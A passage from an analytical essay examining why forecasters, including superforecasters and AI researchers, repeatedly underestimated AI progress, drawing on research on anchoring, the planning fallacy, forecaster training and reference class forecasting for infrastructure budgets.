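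If base rates are the cause, the people best trained to use them should do worst at first and then revise most as the old reference class fails. Superforecasters fit this well. In the 2022 tournament they gave the AI outcomes much lower probabilities than the experts did, and between 2025 and 2026 they raised their forecast of AI's impact by twice as much as the experts. In summer 2025 their most common answer was that AI would be a technology of the decade, and by the following spring it was a technology of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they now expect AI to reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success two years earlier than the experts do. Anchoring doesn't obviously explain why superforecasters started lower than the experts or revised more. However, their lower starting point left them further to move, and they probably knew less about AI, so some of their catching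 up may be ordinary learning.

A slowdown would be the best test of whether low forecasts came from expecting fast trends to fade. Forecasters who had expected this all along would be about right. Conservative forecasters would be slow to notice the change, and anchored ones would keep using the last fast rate, so both would go from forecasting too low to forecasting too high. The time horizon hasn't slowed, so the main test is still to come. SWE-bench Verified did slow in 2025, well short of its maximum, and the forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were too high. On that benchmark, at least, forecasters weren't assuming that fast trends fade.

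If forecasters were anchoring rather than using base rates, their forecasts should follow whichever number was on display instead of the history of similar events. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast matches METR's headline doubling time. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved partly because it switched to METR's newer series, but that series was better evidence, which good forecasters should follow.

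Mathematics points the other way. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. The chance of another solution within two and a half years is then:

1 − 0.96^2.5 ≈ 10%

The median LEAP expert gave exactly 10% for AI solving or helping to solve one by 2027. For 2040 the same calculation gives 46%, and the experts gave 60%, so they expected AI to raise the rate somewhat over the longer run. Nobody knows how many of them did this calculation, but the base rate alone gives their 2027 forecast, so we don't need to assume a mistake to explain it.

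| Question | Conservatism | Anchoring | Base rates | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the miss shrink once the forecaster accepts the trend? | Slowly | As soon as they recalculate | Within about a year | Quickly for Todd; not for the LEAP experts by May 2026 |
| Do superforecasters start worst and revise most? | No reason to | No reason to | Yes | Yes, though they also had further to go |
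| What happens to the errors when growth slows? | They reverse for a while | They reverse for a while | They mostly disappear | Reversed on SWE-bench Verified; no slowdown yet in time horizons |
| What do forecasts follow? | The forecaster's last forecast | The number on display | The history of similar events | METR's headline for time horizons; past solutions for Millennium problems |

In the table, base rates are the best-supported explanation for the 2022 tournament and the mathematics forecasts, and anchoring is the best-supported explanation for the LEAP panel's time horizons. The record clearly shows little of what conservatism predicts, though the group averages keep drifting in the same direction, which is compatible with it. I would not put much weight on any single row, because the forecasters differ from question to question and several rows rest on one or two cases.

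### Who chooses the reference class?

An obvious objection is that a base rate depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses. Armstrong and Sotala illustrate this with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put AI in the same class as transistor counts, hard-disk sizes and network capacity, and so expected it to grow exponentially as they had. A sceptic who puts AI in the class of past AI predictions expects the next predicted date to slip. If forecasters can choose any class they like, they can defend any failed forecast as a sensible use of base rates.

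Todd gives an example from mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this year's advances. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI claims, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Technology executives who promise breakthroughs are a reference class, and Marcus had reason to think their record was poor.

Forecasters can check a reference class against results instead of arguing about it. Todd has done this for the leaders of AI companies, and finds that it would have worked well to assume their six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months to come true. That base rate is much more useful than "executives exaggerate". In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend. Group medians were far more accurate than individuals, but even they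 showed no sign of beating the rule. The comparison covered more than AI, but anyone could have used the trend rule.

Forecasters can also give weight to several reference classes at once and adjust the weights as results come in. In the table of weights, the forecasters who started at 10% and 50% were 14 points apart a year later. The choice of class is a judgment, but it matters less with each result as long as the forecaster keeps adjusting the weights. Only someone who gave the faster trend almost no chance at the start could still favor the old one.

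The reply is weaker for events that happen once. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between advances that come from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, and those that need a new insight, which they don't. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age suggested to them that it was probably not about to fall. In 2012 it had been open for 153 years. If that year was a random moment in the problem's life, the chance of a proof within the next 14 years was:

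14 / (153 + 14) ≈ 8%

Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof, found with Claude, in November 2026. An 8% forecast was reasonable in 2012, and nothing in the history of the problem would have improved it. The ways people could look for proofs changed after that. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by setting thousands of AI agents to work on it, which is more like steady work and spending than waiting for one person's insight.

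A forecaster in 2025 had some warning of this, because AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad that July and was improving quickly on FrontierMath. Todd knew about both and still gave only a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. That was a reasonable guess at the time about which reference class the problems belonged to, and there were no past cases to check it against.

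## Why does knowing about the error not remove it?

Cotra's March 2026 post about forecasting too low has the word "again" in its title, and Todd, Lifland and Steinhardt have also published their own forecasting errors. A forecaster who knows that their forecasts run low could raise the next one, and Joe Carlsmith has argued that consistency demands something like this. Carlsmith's essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), is about fear of an AI catastrophe, but the reasoning applies equally to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

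### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith noticed that people became much more worried each time a better AI system came out. That makes sense if the system surprised them. If they had expected it, they should have worried earlier, because a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

The essay's example is GPT-6, which in 2023 was still a hypothetical model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be:

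0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Carlsmith suspects that people don't consult their future reaction when they estimate the risk from AI. When they picture a frightening GPT-6 that is still far off, they might put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, which makes their overall estimate today 18%. Then they meet the actual model and jump to 50%. In principle, a bookmaker could exploit them. They would agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be frightening, they will sell the bookmaker a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then. When the time comes, they will value it at $50.

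Carlsmith made this mistake too. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then. These estimates imply a risk of about 8% once such AI exists, but Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened when facing it than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon afterwards, Carlsmith more than doubled the risk estimate.

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which limits how much they should expect to change their mind. If today's probability is *p*, and there is a chance *q* of later reaching *x* times *p* or more, that average is at least q × x × p. It can't exceed *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. The superforecasters who in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold should therefore have seen at most a one in ten chance that they would ever raise it to 23%. If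 they thought such a rise was more likely than that, their own beliefs implied a forecast above 2.3%.

Carlsmith thinks the error persists because people can accept a forecast in the abstract without it ever feeling real to them. Carlsmith had fully expected researchers to put AI characters into a simulated town, and a friend had predicted much the same months earlier. When a paper describing one appeared in April 2023, Carlsmith learned nothing new from it but still felt a jolt, and was briefly more inclined to believe that our own world is a simulation.

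### When upward revisions are no mistake

Carlsmith writes that the direction of a revision is often predictable, and that only its average has to be zero. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. You can predict today, with 80% confidence, that you will see no sign and your risk will rise to 10%, but 8% is still the right estimate.

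Many AI forecasters may be in that position. Someone who thinks a fast trend will probably continue, but might stall, will usually revise upwards a little each year that it doesn't stall. One reader of the essay added that economists have found the same pattern in interest rates, where markets seem to revise predictably because they are learning about a slow-moving trend.

Carlsmith's argument can show that a forecaster made a mistake only if the revisions are large. In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance of a time horizon above 40 hours. By March, Cotra's central guess was over 100 hours, which puts that chance above 50%. Even if the 20% was reasonable, the chance of a revision that large could have been as high as 40%. Cotra may well have made a mistake, but the argument alone doesn't prove it.

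It isn't always right to adopt a future reaction in advance. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a fear of flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate now. Someone who gets carried away on the day of every model release is in a similar position. Carlsmith generally trusts the later self more, because it has seen more, but considers this a judgment call.

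### Knowing the direction but not the size

Forecasters who know they under-update still have to decide how much to correct, and the correction can make their forecasts worse. In the year to June 2022, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise by 0.7 in log odds, but it rose by 2.6, to 50%. A forecaster who then expected another rise of 2.6 would have predicted 93% for June 2023. One who still expected 0.7 would have predicted 67%, much closer to the actual score of about 70%.

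The jump in 2022 came largely from one model, so it was a poor guide to the next year. A forecaster in July 2022 could not have been sure of that. An older record would not have helped either, because the Metaculus questions resolved by 2021 had shown little bias in either direction. Whether a past error calls for a correction depends on whether the next case belongs to the same period, and forecasters usually find that out afterwards.

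Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours shows the same difficulty, since so far it looks like a bigger miss than the original 24.

### Students who knew they were always late

Psychologists have studied people who know about an error and repeat it, mostly by asking them when they will finish their work. People who commit the planning fallacy believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The paper *Backward planning* describes the fallacy as common across personal, academic and work tasks.

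Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished had predicted 34 days on average and took 55. The students also gave a date assuming that everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by then. Yet in a classroom survey, students said that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected.

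In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, and only 7% concerned past experience. Buehler and colleagues then tested whether reminding students of past experience would help. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish without a prompt. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group also recalled this, then described how they might end up finishing this exercise at their usual time.

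| | No prompt | Recalled past work | Recalled it and linked it to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of the miss, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. When the students linked it to the task, the bias disappeared and their misses were spread evenly between too early and too late, but their predictions were no more accurate. They usually finished about a day before the deadline, and predictions based only on that habit would have been much too late. The students knew which way they tended to err, but even their own records would have led them to correct by the wrong amount.

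Buehler and colleagues also found one way that people discount past experience. When students finished late, the causes they gave were more temporary than those given by students who finished on time (4.5 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). AI forecasters have good specific explanations for many of their misses. Minerva's paper appeared one day before a deadline, the AI Digest survey printed an old revenue figure, and Cotra counted from the wrong date. These explanations are true, but together they could leave a forecaster feeling no need to change the next forecast. This is an inference from a study of students' homework, and none of these forecasters has said that it happened.

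The students were predicting when they would finish their own work, whereas most AI forecasters are predicting somebody else's. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when another student would finish. The observers paid more attention to that student's past and predicted dates that were too late. AI forecasting might work the same way, with company leaders predicting dates that are too early for their own systems and outsiders predicting dates that are too late. Todd found that what company leaders predict will take six months takes between six and 18. The comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that outsiders rely on base rates.

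### Seeing the error in other people

Perhaps people accept that forecasters underestimate AI progress but make an exception for themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases and asked how strongly each applied to them and to the average American. On a nine-point scale, the students rated themselves 5.3 and the average American 6.8. The gap was smaller in a second class, where students rated themselves 5.1 and their classmates 5.9.

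In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with their peers on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and answered a question about how an objective measure would compare with their ratings. Only 19 of the 79 said it would be less flattering. Most said their ratings were accurate, and about one in eight thought they had been too modest.

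The bias blind spot doesn't transfer well to AI forecasters. Pronin and colleagues also found that students rated themselves no less prone to the planning fallacy than their classmates. People notice a missed deadline, but they rarely notice a bias that leaves no trace. A dated numerical forecast is much more like a deadline, and Cotra and Todd have not denied their errors. Pronin and colleagues remark, from their own experience with manuscripts, that admitting to the planning fallacy afterwards doesn't seem to prevent the next case. The blind spot is more plausible among commentators who never gave a number and so have no miss to look at.

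### Do warnings work against anchoring?

Anchoring gives a cleaner test, because an experimenter can warn people about it just before they answer. Psychologists at the University of Virginia gave students an identification number between 1928 and 1935, asked whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then asked them to estimate the number of physicians. Students who saw no identification number guessed 219 on average, while one group that saw one guessed 745.

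The study had 408 students, and the psychologists warned most of those who saw a number, varying the timing and wording. Three groups learned, before comparing their number with the phone book, that having a large number in mind tends to push answers up. They averaged between 487 and 539, which removes between two fifths and half of the excess, although the differences between warned and unwarned groups were not statistically clear. The group that averaged 745 was warned after answering and could then revise. Its average fell but stayed well above 219. Another group was wrongly told that large numbers push answers down, and averaged 641. The psychologists' explanation was that people who know the direction of the effect still can't tell how large it was in their own case. Students who were sure that the number had not influenced them at all averaged 365.

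Epley and Gilovich thought in 2005 that warnings would work better on anchors people come up with themselves than on anchors given to them, which would help forecasters who start from a remembered doubling time. They asked 48 people at a Boston railway station questions of both kinds, and the warned group moved further from its own anchors but not from the ones it was given. Later replications have not supported this result. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment with 207 students online, 195 in a laboratory and 197 local residents. The warning helped slightly in one group, did nothing in another and had the opposite effect in the third. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three more replications with 657 people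 in total and found plenty of anchoring but no sign that warnings reduced either kind. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication from 2021.

Effort may still help when people are certain which way to adjust. Simmons and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that in that case people who were motivated to be accurate moved further from both kinds of anchor. AI forecasters are not always certain. In 2025 Cotra's forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue. The underlying theory is also in doubt, since *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from an anchor in a single direction.

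The closest AI example is Cotra's revenue forecast for 2026. Cotra had just traced the previous year's miss, unprompted, to a growth factor that was too low. In the same month, Cotra meant to apply fivefold growth to the new forecast but wrote down 3.6-fold. This is only one slip by one forecaster.

### The cost of being wrong alone

Carlsmith suspects that the main obstacles to changing one's mind quickly are social, such as embarrassment, status and loyalty to a group. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein made a more exact version of this argument in 1990. They argued that managers who care about their reputation may copy one another's investments against their own judgment, because a mistake that everyone makes hurts a manager's reputation less than a mistake made alone.

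Suppose a forecaster has to publish either the consensus view, that progress will be slow, or a bold forecast that it will be fast. Being right alone earns 2 points of reputation and being wrong alone costs 6. Being wrong with everyone else costs 1, and being right with everyone else changes nothing. If *p* is the forecaster's probability of fast progress, the bold forecast is worth publishing only if:

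2p − 6(1 − p) > −p, which means p > 67%

Now suppose the forecaster looks back over a string of low forecasts and raises *p* from 40% to 60%. After this update, they will still publish the slow forecast. The point values are invented, but wherever being wrong alone is penalized much more than being wrong with others, there will be a range of beliefs that forecasters won't publish.

The incentive can also favor bold forecasts. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters in a contest with a single winner should exaggerate their differences from everyone else, because someone who is right along with the crowd is unlikely to win. AI commentary is somewhat like such a contest, since a scenario of very fast progress can make its writers famous. Reputation also can't explain every low forecast. Hypermind's entrants were competing for prize money, and presumably few had a public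 position on school mathematics problems to protect.

### Cotra's 10%

Bold AI forecasts attract criticism. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's prediction about mathematics, and Todd's critics called a 2025 article company hype. But it is much harder to find a case where criticism, or the fear of it, changed a numerical forecast, and only one comes close.

In the January post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Cotra's test was whether a company could fire all its technical staff, from research leads to engineers, and see progress slow by only 25%. A few other AI forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress than Cotra does, later told Cotra that 10% seemed a bit high. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that 10% felt about right "again".

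That word suggests that Cotra had doubted the number in the meantime, though Cotra published no lower figure. Even if the comments did have an effect, it may not have been through social pressure. Disagreement from well-informed people is evidence, and moving towards their view is often correct. The commenters' view was also reasonable, since Cotra still thought full automation much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026, and AI still lagged human researchers in judgment and creativity.

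Of these explanations, the difficulty of judging how much to correct has the most direct support among AI forecasters, because it shows in their published numbers. Cotra has also described relying on a remembered rule, and Carlsmith has described his gut lagging behind his stated beliefs, though this was about worry. The evidence for the planning fallacy and the blind spot comes from studies of students, so applying it to forecasters is an inference. The reputational explanation rests mainly on theory.

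Cotra and the critics will learn very little from how her 10% forecast turns out. If AI companies still need their researchers on 31 December, Cotra will have given that outcome a 90% probability and someone who said 3% will have given it 97%, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. It would take about 30 independent questions like this, all ending the same way, to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

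## Can training and practice make forecasters update enough?

A brief warning does little against anchoring, but forecasters can also take a course, practise on questions that close within months, argue with teammates and track their scores. The best evidence on these methods comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team led by Tetlock and Mellers that won the forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015.

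### What an hour of training did

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report on the tournament's first two years. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to one of two 45-minute courses or to no course. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office before 2012, and could change them until each question closed.

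Of the two courses, the one on probability worked better. It taught people to find a reference class, average estimates from polls, models and experts, extend past trends, and avoid overconfidence and base-rate neglect. The other taught people to imagine more possible futures, and also warned them against predicting too much change.

The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5. The table gives average scores for the first year, grouped by when people made the forecast.

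| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no course | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability course | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

For people working alone, the course cut the score by 9% in the first week and 6% in the last. Joining a team cut it by 5% in the first week and 29% in the last. The last-week figure matters more here because by then a good forecast depends on having taken in the news. Team members sent each other articles and explained their reasons, and those who commented more were more accurate. Teams kept their advantage after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people revised, so more frequent revision doesn't fully explain it.

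The benefit of the course lasted a season of eight to ten months. Volunteers repeated the training each year, so it's unclear from the tournament whether the benefit would have lasted longer. Over four seasons, trained people working alone scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained people.

Experience without the course didn't measurably help. Untrained volunteers who came back for the second year did no better than untrained newcomers. In the third year they did 9% worse, though that year's newcomers included forecasters from rival teams.

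It is also doubtful that the course taught people to update. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked the principles they had used for each forecast. Those who cited a comparison class were more accurate than the rest, while those who cited "adjust and update" were not. This suggests that the course worked mainly by improving people's starting estimates, though people may have cited comparison classes mostly on easier questions.

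### Why small steps go with accuracy

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 forecasters who worked alone in the tournament revised their forecasts. They measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made rare, large ones. Superforecasters changed their forecasts by an average of 11 percentage points at a time, and everyone else by 20.

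Atanasov and colleagues warn against advising forecasters to take smaller steps. Small steps went mostly with accurate first forecasts, which need little revision, so they were largely a sign of early accuracy and not the cause of later accuracy. Frequent revision was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of last ones. People who logged in only to re-enter their old number did slightly worse than others.

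In a simulation, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts worse by up to 4%, while larger ones improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. So these forecasters under-updated slightly, and the most cautious ones would have gained most from larger revisions.

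This seems to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that forecasts in the same tournament moved too much. Both can be true if people shift back and forth on minor news but end up changing their forecasts slightly too little given all the news together.

Updating in small steps becomes a handicap when a trend breaks. The forecaster in the earlier calculation gave the faster growth in METR's time horizons a 20% chance at the start of 2026. The table compares the probabilities that the evidence justified with those of someone who always moves 11 points.

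| | Start | After Opus 4.6 | After Mythos Preview | After the November update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full updating | 20% | 31% | 54% | 92% |
| 11-point steps | 20% | 31% | 42% | 53% |

The habit of updating in small steps gets the first step exactly right, so it looks like good judgment until the evidence gets strong. Atanasov and colleagues found that small updates were associated with accuracy, but they say this may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where data arrive in a few highly informative batches. AI model releases look more like drug trials than diplomacy. However, the tournament they studied did include questions on the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis, and small steps were still associated with accuracy on questions where the status quo changed.

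### Games and videos

The intelligence agency that ran the tournament also paid for training to reduce particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues ran two experiments with about 240 people each. Some played a detective game for about an hour, and others watched a half-hour video. After each level of the game, players saw how biased their choices had been and did practice problems with immediate answers. The video explained the same biases but gave no feedback.

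The second experiment covered anchoring and two other biases. Players' overall bias scores fell by 32% immediately and were still 24% lower three months later. On anchoring alone, the video worked as well as the game, so the game's feedback had no detectable added benefit. Most attempts to remove anchoring with a warning do much worse.

The first experiment covered the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what you already believe. The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases immediately afterwards, but the game reduced their bias more. Recognising an error and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills, which may be why forecasters can describe their mistake well and then repeat it.

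The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking similar tests twice. Another weakness is that the tests used short questions about the biases, not forecasts.

In a test closer to real work, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered the first game to graduate business students in Paris. Some played it before and others after an unannounced class exercise, in which each student had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race. The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. A graph of engine failures by temperature looks inconclusive, and students have to compare it with a second graph, of the races without failures, to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold.

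Among the untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the trained ones. The students picked their own training dates, so the groups weren't random, and the trained students scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference remained when Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within a day before or after the exercise.

Even after training, most students got the racing problem wrong. The problem resembles the one facing readers of METR's January 2026 announcement, where the faster growth rates appeared below the familiar one. But the students made one decision about one set of facts, gave no probabilities, and never had to revise anything as new results came in.

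### Considering the opposite

A much easier method is to ask people to imagine that the truth is the opposite of what they think. Psychologists tested it in two experiments in 1984, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and it worked without feedback.

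Listing counterarguments has also reduced anchoring. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a number they had just seen, the number influenced them less. Asking for arguments gives people a specific task, unlike telling them to be unbiased.

An AI forecaster could do this in a few minutes. If Cotra had asked in January why 24 hours might be far too low, she would probably have thought of the recent growth rate. The forecaster should also ask why the number might be too high, since the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. But the method works only if the forecaster can think of the reasons. In 2021, few people could have explained why the best score on the MATH benchmark would reach 50% within a year.

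### The superforecasters' record on AI

The superforecasters' record is the strongest reason to doubt that any benefit of training and practice carries over to AI. The tournament selected them for accuracy, and many had presumably taken its courses, yet in 2022 they gave much lower probabilities than the specialists did to AI results that later occurred.

One question in the tournament's first year shows how good habits can lead to this. In September 2011, the organisers asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on average, the same as someone who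 said 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone averaged 1.31, equivalent to 19%.

The trained teams' approach was reasonable because it loses a little accuracy on rare surprises and gains more on all the questions where nothing happens. But from 2022 to 2025, surprises in AI were frequent and in the same direction.

The training was also too weak to have closed the gap. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, which scores 1.91 on the tournament's scale. The training improved scores by about 10% on average, and an improvement of 10% would bring that score to 1.72, equivalent to a forecast of 7%.

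Defenders of superforecasters make two points. Superforecasters were as accurate as the specialists across all of the 2022 questions, which is a reason to trust them on a mixed set of topics but doesn't help someone who needs a forecast about AI. They also later revised their view of AI's effect on society more than the experts did. This is better evidence of updating, but in the same spring their median forecast for METR's time horizon, the forecast the new data was most relevant to, stayed on the old trend.

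None of this shows that training made them worse at forecasting AI, because nobody compared trained and untrained superforecasters.

### A routine the evidence supports

What might a forecaster do every few months, then? The evidence supports some parts of a routine better than others.

The forecaster should start by writing down a median, an 80% range and a date on which the answer will be known. They should avoid 0% and 100%, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can change either. In the tournament, early forecasts of 100% came true only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to a lack of updating. Next to the median, the forecaster should also write the growth rate it implies, the latest measured rate, and a few reasons each why the forecast could be too low or too high.

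The forecaster should then review each forecast on a schedule. Frequent revision was correlated with accurate final forecasts, and scheduled reviews also prompt people to notice slow changes that never make the news. Discussing the reasons for a forecast with a few others probably helps too, given the teams' results, as long as they don't all get their numbers from the same chart.

The last part is a rule, written before the result arrives, for how far each possible result will move the forecast. Suppose that the best 50% time horizon is 40 hours, and that a forecaster thinks it equally likely to double every seven months or every three and a half. After seven months the slow rate gives 80 hours and the fast one 160. If the measurement error again has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the forecaster can fill in this table on the first day:

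| Reading after seven months | Probability of the fast rate | Forecast for a year after the start |
|---|---|---|
| 57 hours | 6% | 140 hours |
| 80 hours | 20% | 170 hours |
| 113 hours | 50% | 240 hours |
| 160 hours | 80% | 340 hours |
| 226 hours | 94% | 400 hours |

The forecast begins at 240 hours. The last column averages the two rates' predictions on a logarithmic scale, weighted by each rate's probability. A reading above about 370 hours or below about 35 would be more than two standard deviations from both predictions, which suggests that neither rate is right and that the forecaster should draw up a new list.

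None of these experiments tested a rule fixed in advance, so the case for one rests on arithmetic and on the mistakes it could prevent. Such a rule stops a forecaster from dismissing a result as unimportant after seeing that it is inconvenient. It also limits large jumps, such as Cotra's jump to over 100 hours in March. Writing the table forces the forecaster to look up the recent rate at the start.

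The rule gives good updates only if its inputs are accurate. If the measurement error is a full doubling, a reading of 160 hours should raise the probability of the fast rate to 62% rather than 80%. Someone who wants to keep their old forecast can assume a large error and call it caution, but at least they have to do so before they see the result.

The last step is scoring, which should cover forecasts about AI. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters, who get clear feedback on rain every day, are still overconfident about general knowledge, so a good record on elections may not carry over to AI.

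Feedback on AI forecasts also arrives more slowly than it seems. Forecasters studied by Atanasov and colleagues answered an average of 113 questions each, on topics as unrelated as Syrian politics and Greek debt. A hundred questions about AI benchmarks in a single year, with errors correlated at 0.5, give only about as much information as two independent questions. People forecasting AI would learn faster from a mix of questions that also covers revenue, use at work, robots and new laws, because those forecasts can miss for different reasons.

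## Can forecasts be corrected by rule after they are made?

An alternative to training forecasters is to adjust their forecasts afterwards with a formula fitted to earlier errors, or to drop personal judgment and extend a trend. Builders, weather services and forecasting tournaments have all tried this.

### Uplifts for building projects

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

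Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells this story to introduce reference class forecasting, which turns the expert's answer into a routine with three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Work out how far each of them overran its budget, and how common each size of overrun was.
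3. Raise the new project's estimate by the overrun that matches the risk its backers will accept.

For roads, the reference class was 172 finished projects. Planners had to add 15% to an estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 32% for an 80% chance, so a £100 million motorway estimate becomes £115 million or £132 million. For railways, they had to add 40% and 57%.

The first project to use these figures was a tram line in Edinburgh, in 2004. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants working for the Scottish Parliament applied the railway uplifts to the same base cost and got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The promoters had allowed for optimism, but by this estimate they had not allowed enough for even a 50% chance.

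HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives planners more discretion. They first add the average past overrun for the type of project, which is 51% for an unusual building such as a specialist hospital, so an estimate of £100 million becomes £151 million. They can then reduce this uplift for each cause of overruns they have dealt with. In the Treasury's example, an experienced contractor, a proven design and three other precautions cut the uplift from 51% to 39%, and the estimate falls to £139 million.

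The same optimism can affect these reductions. A writer for LSE, the London School of Economics, objected that the government had let optimism back into the budget of HS2, a high-speed railway, by using plans to reduce risks to justify a smaller uplift. AI forecasters would also be tempted to shrink their corrections, because they can nearly always explain why the last miss was a special case.

### Did the overruns fall?

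*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares British projects before and after the government made the method compulsory in 2003. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Of 39 large transport projects approved after the change, 62% stayed within budgets meant to have a 50% chance of being enough. In the United States, which did not use the method, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budgets meant to have a 70% chance of being enough.

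The "before" figure comes from a different study, which covered many kinds of public projects, and Park counted only completed projects. The uplift also makes budgets larger, so overruns would have fallen even if construction costs had stayed the same. That is fine if the aim is a better forecast, but the drop in overruns doesn't show that anyone managed the projects better.

Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, examined all 138 major road schemes that England completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4%, and schemes in the later half were typically 6% under budget. Chapman credits several reforms, including better cost estimates, stricter approval and better purchasing. For railways, the Department for Transport found that costs rose by 7% on average after uplifts and contingencies. The corrected forecasts were close on average, though the uplifts were only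 part of the reason.

The correction did much less for individual projects, because an uplift shifts the whole distribution without narrowing it. Park's 39 British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

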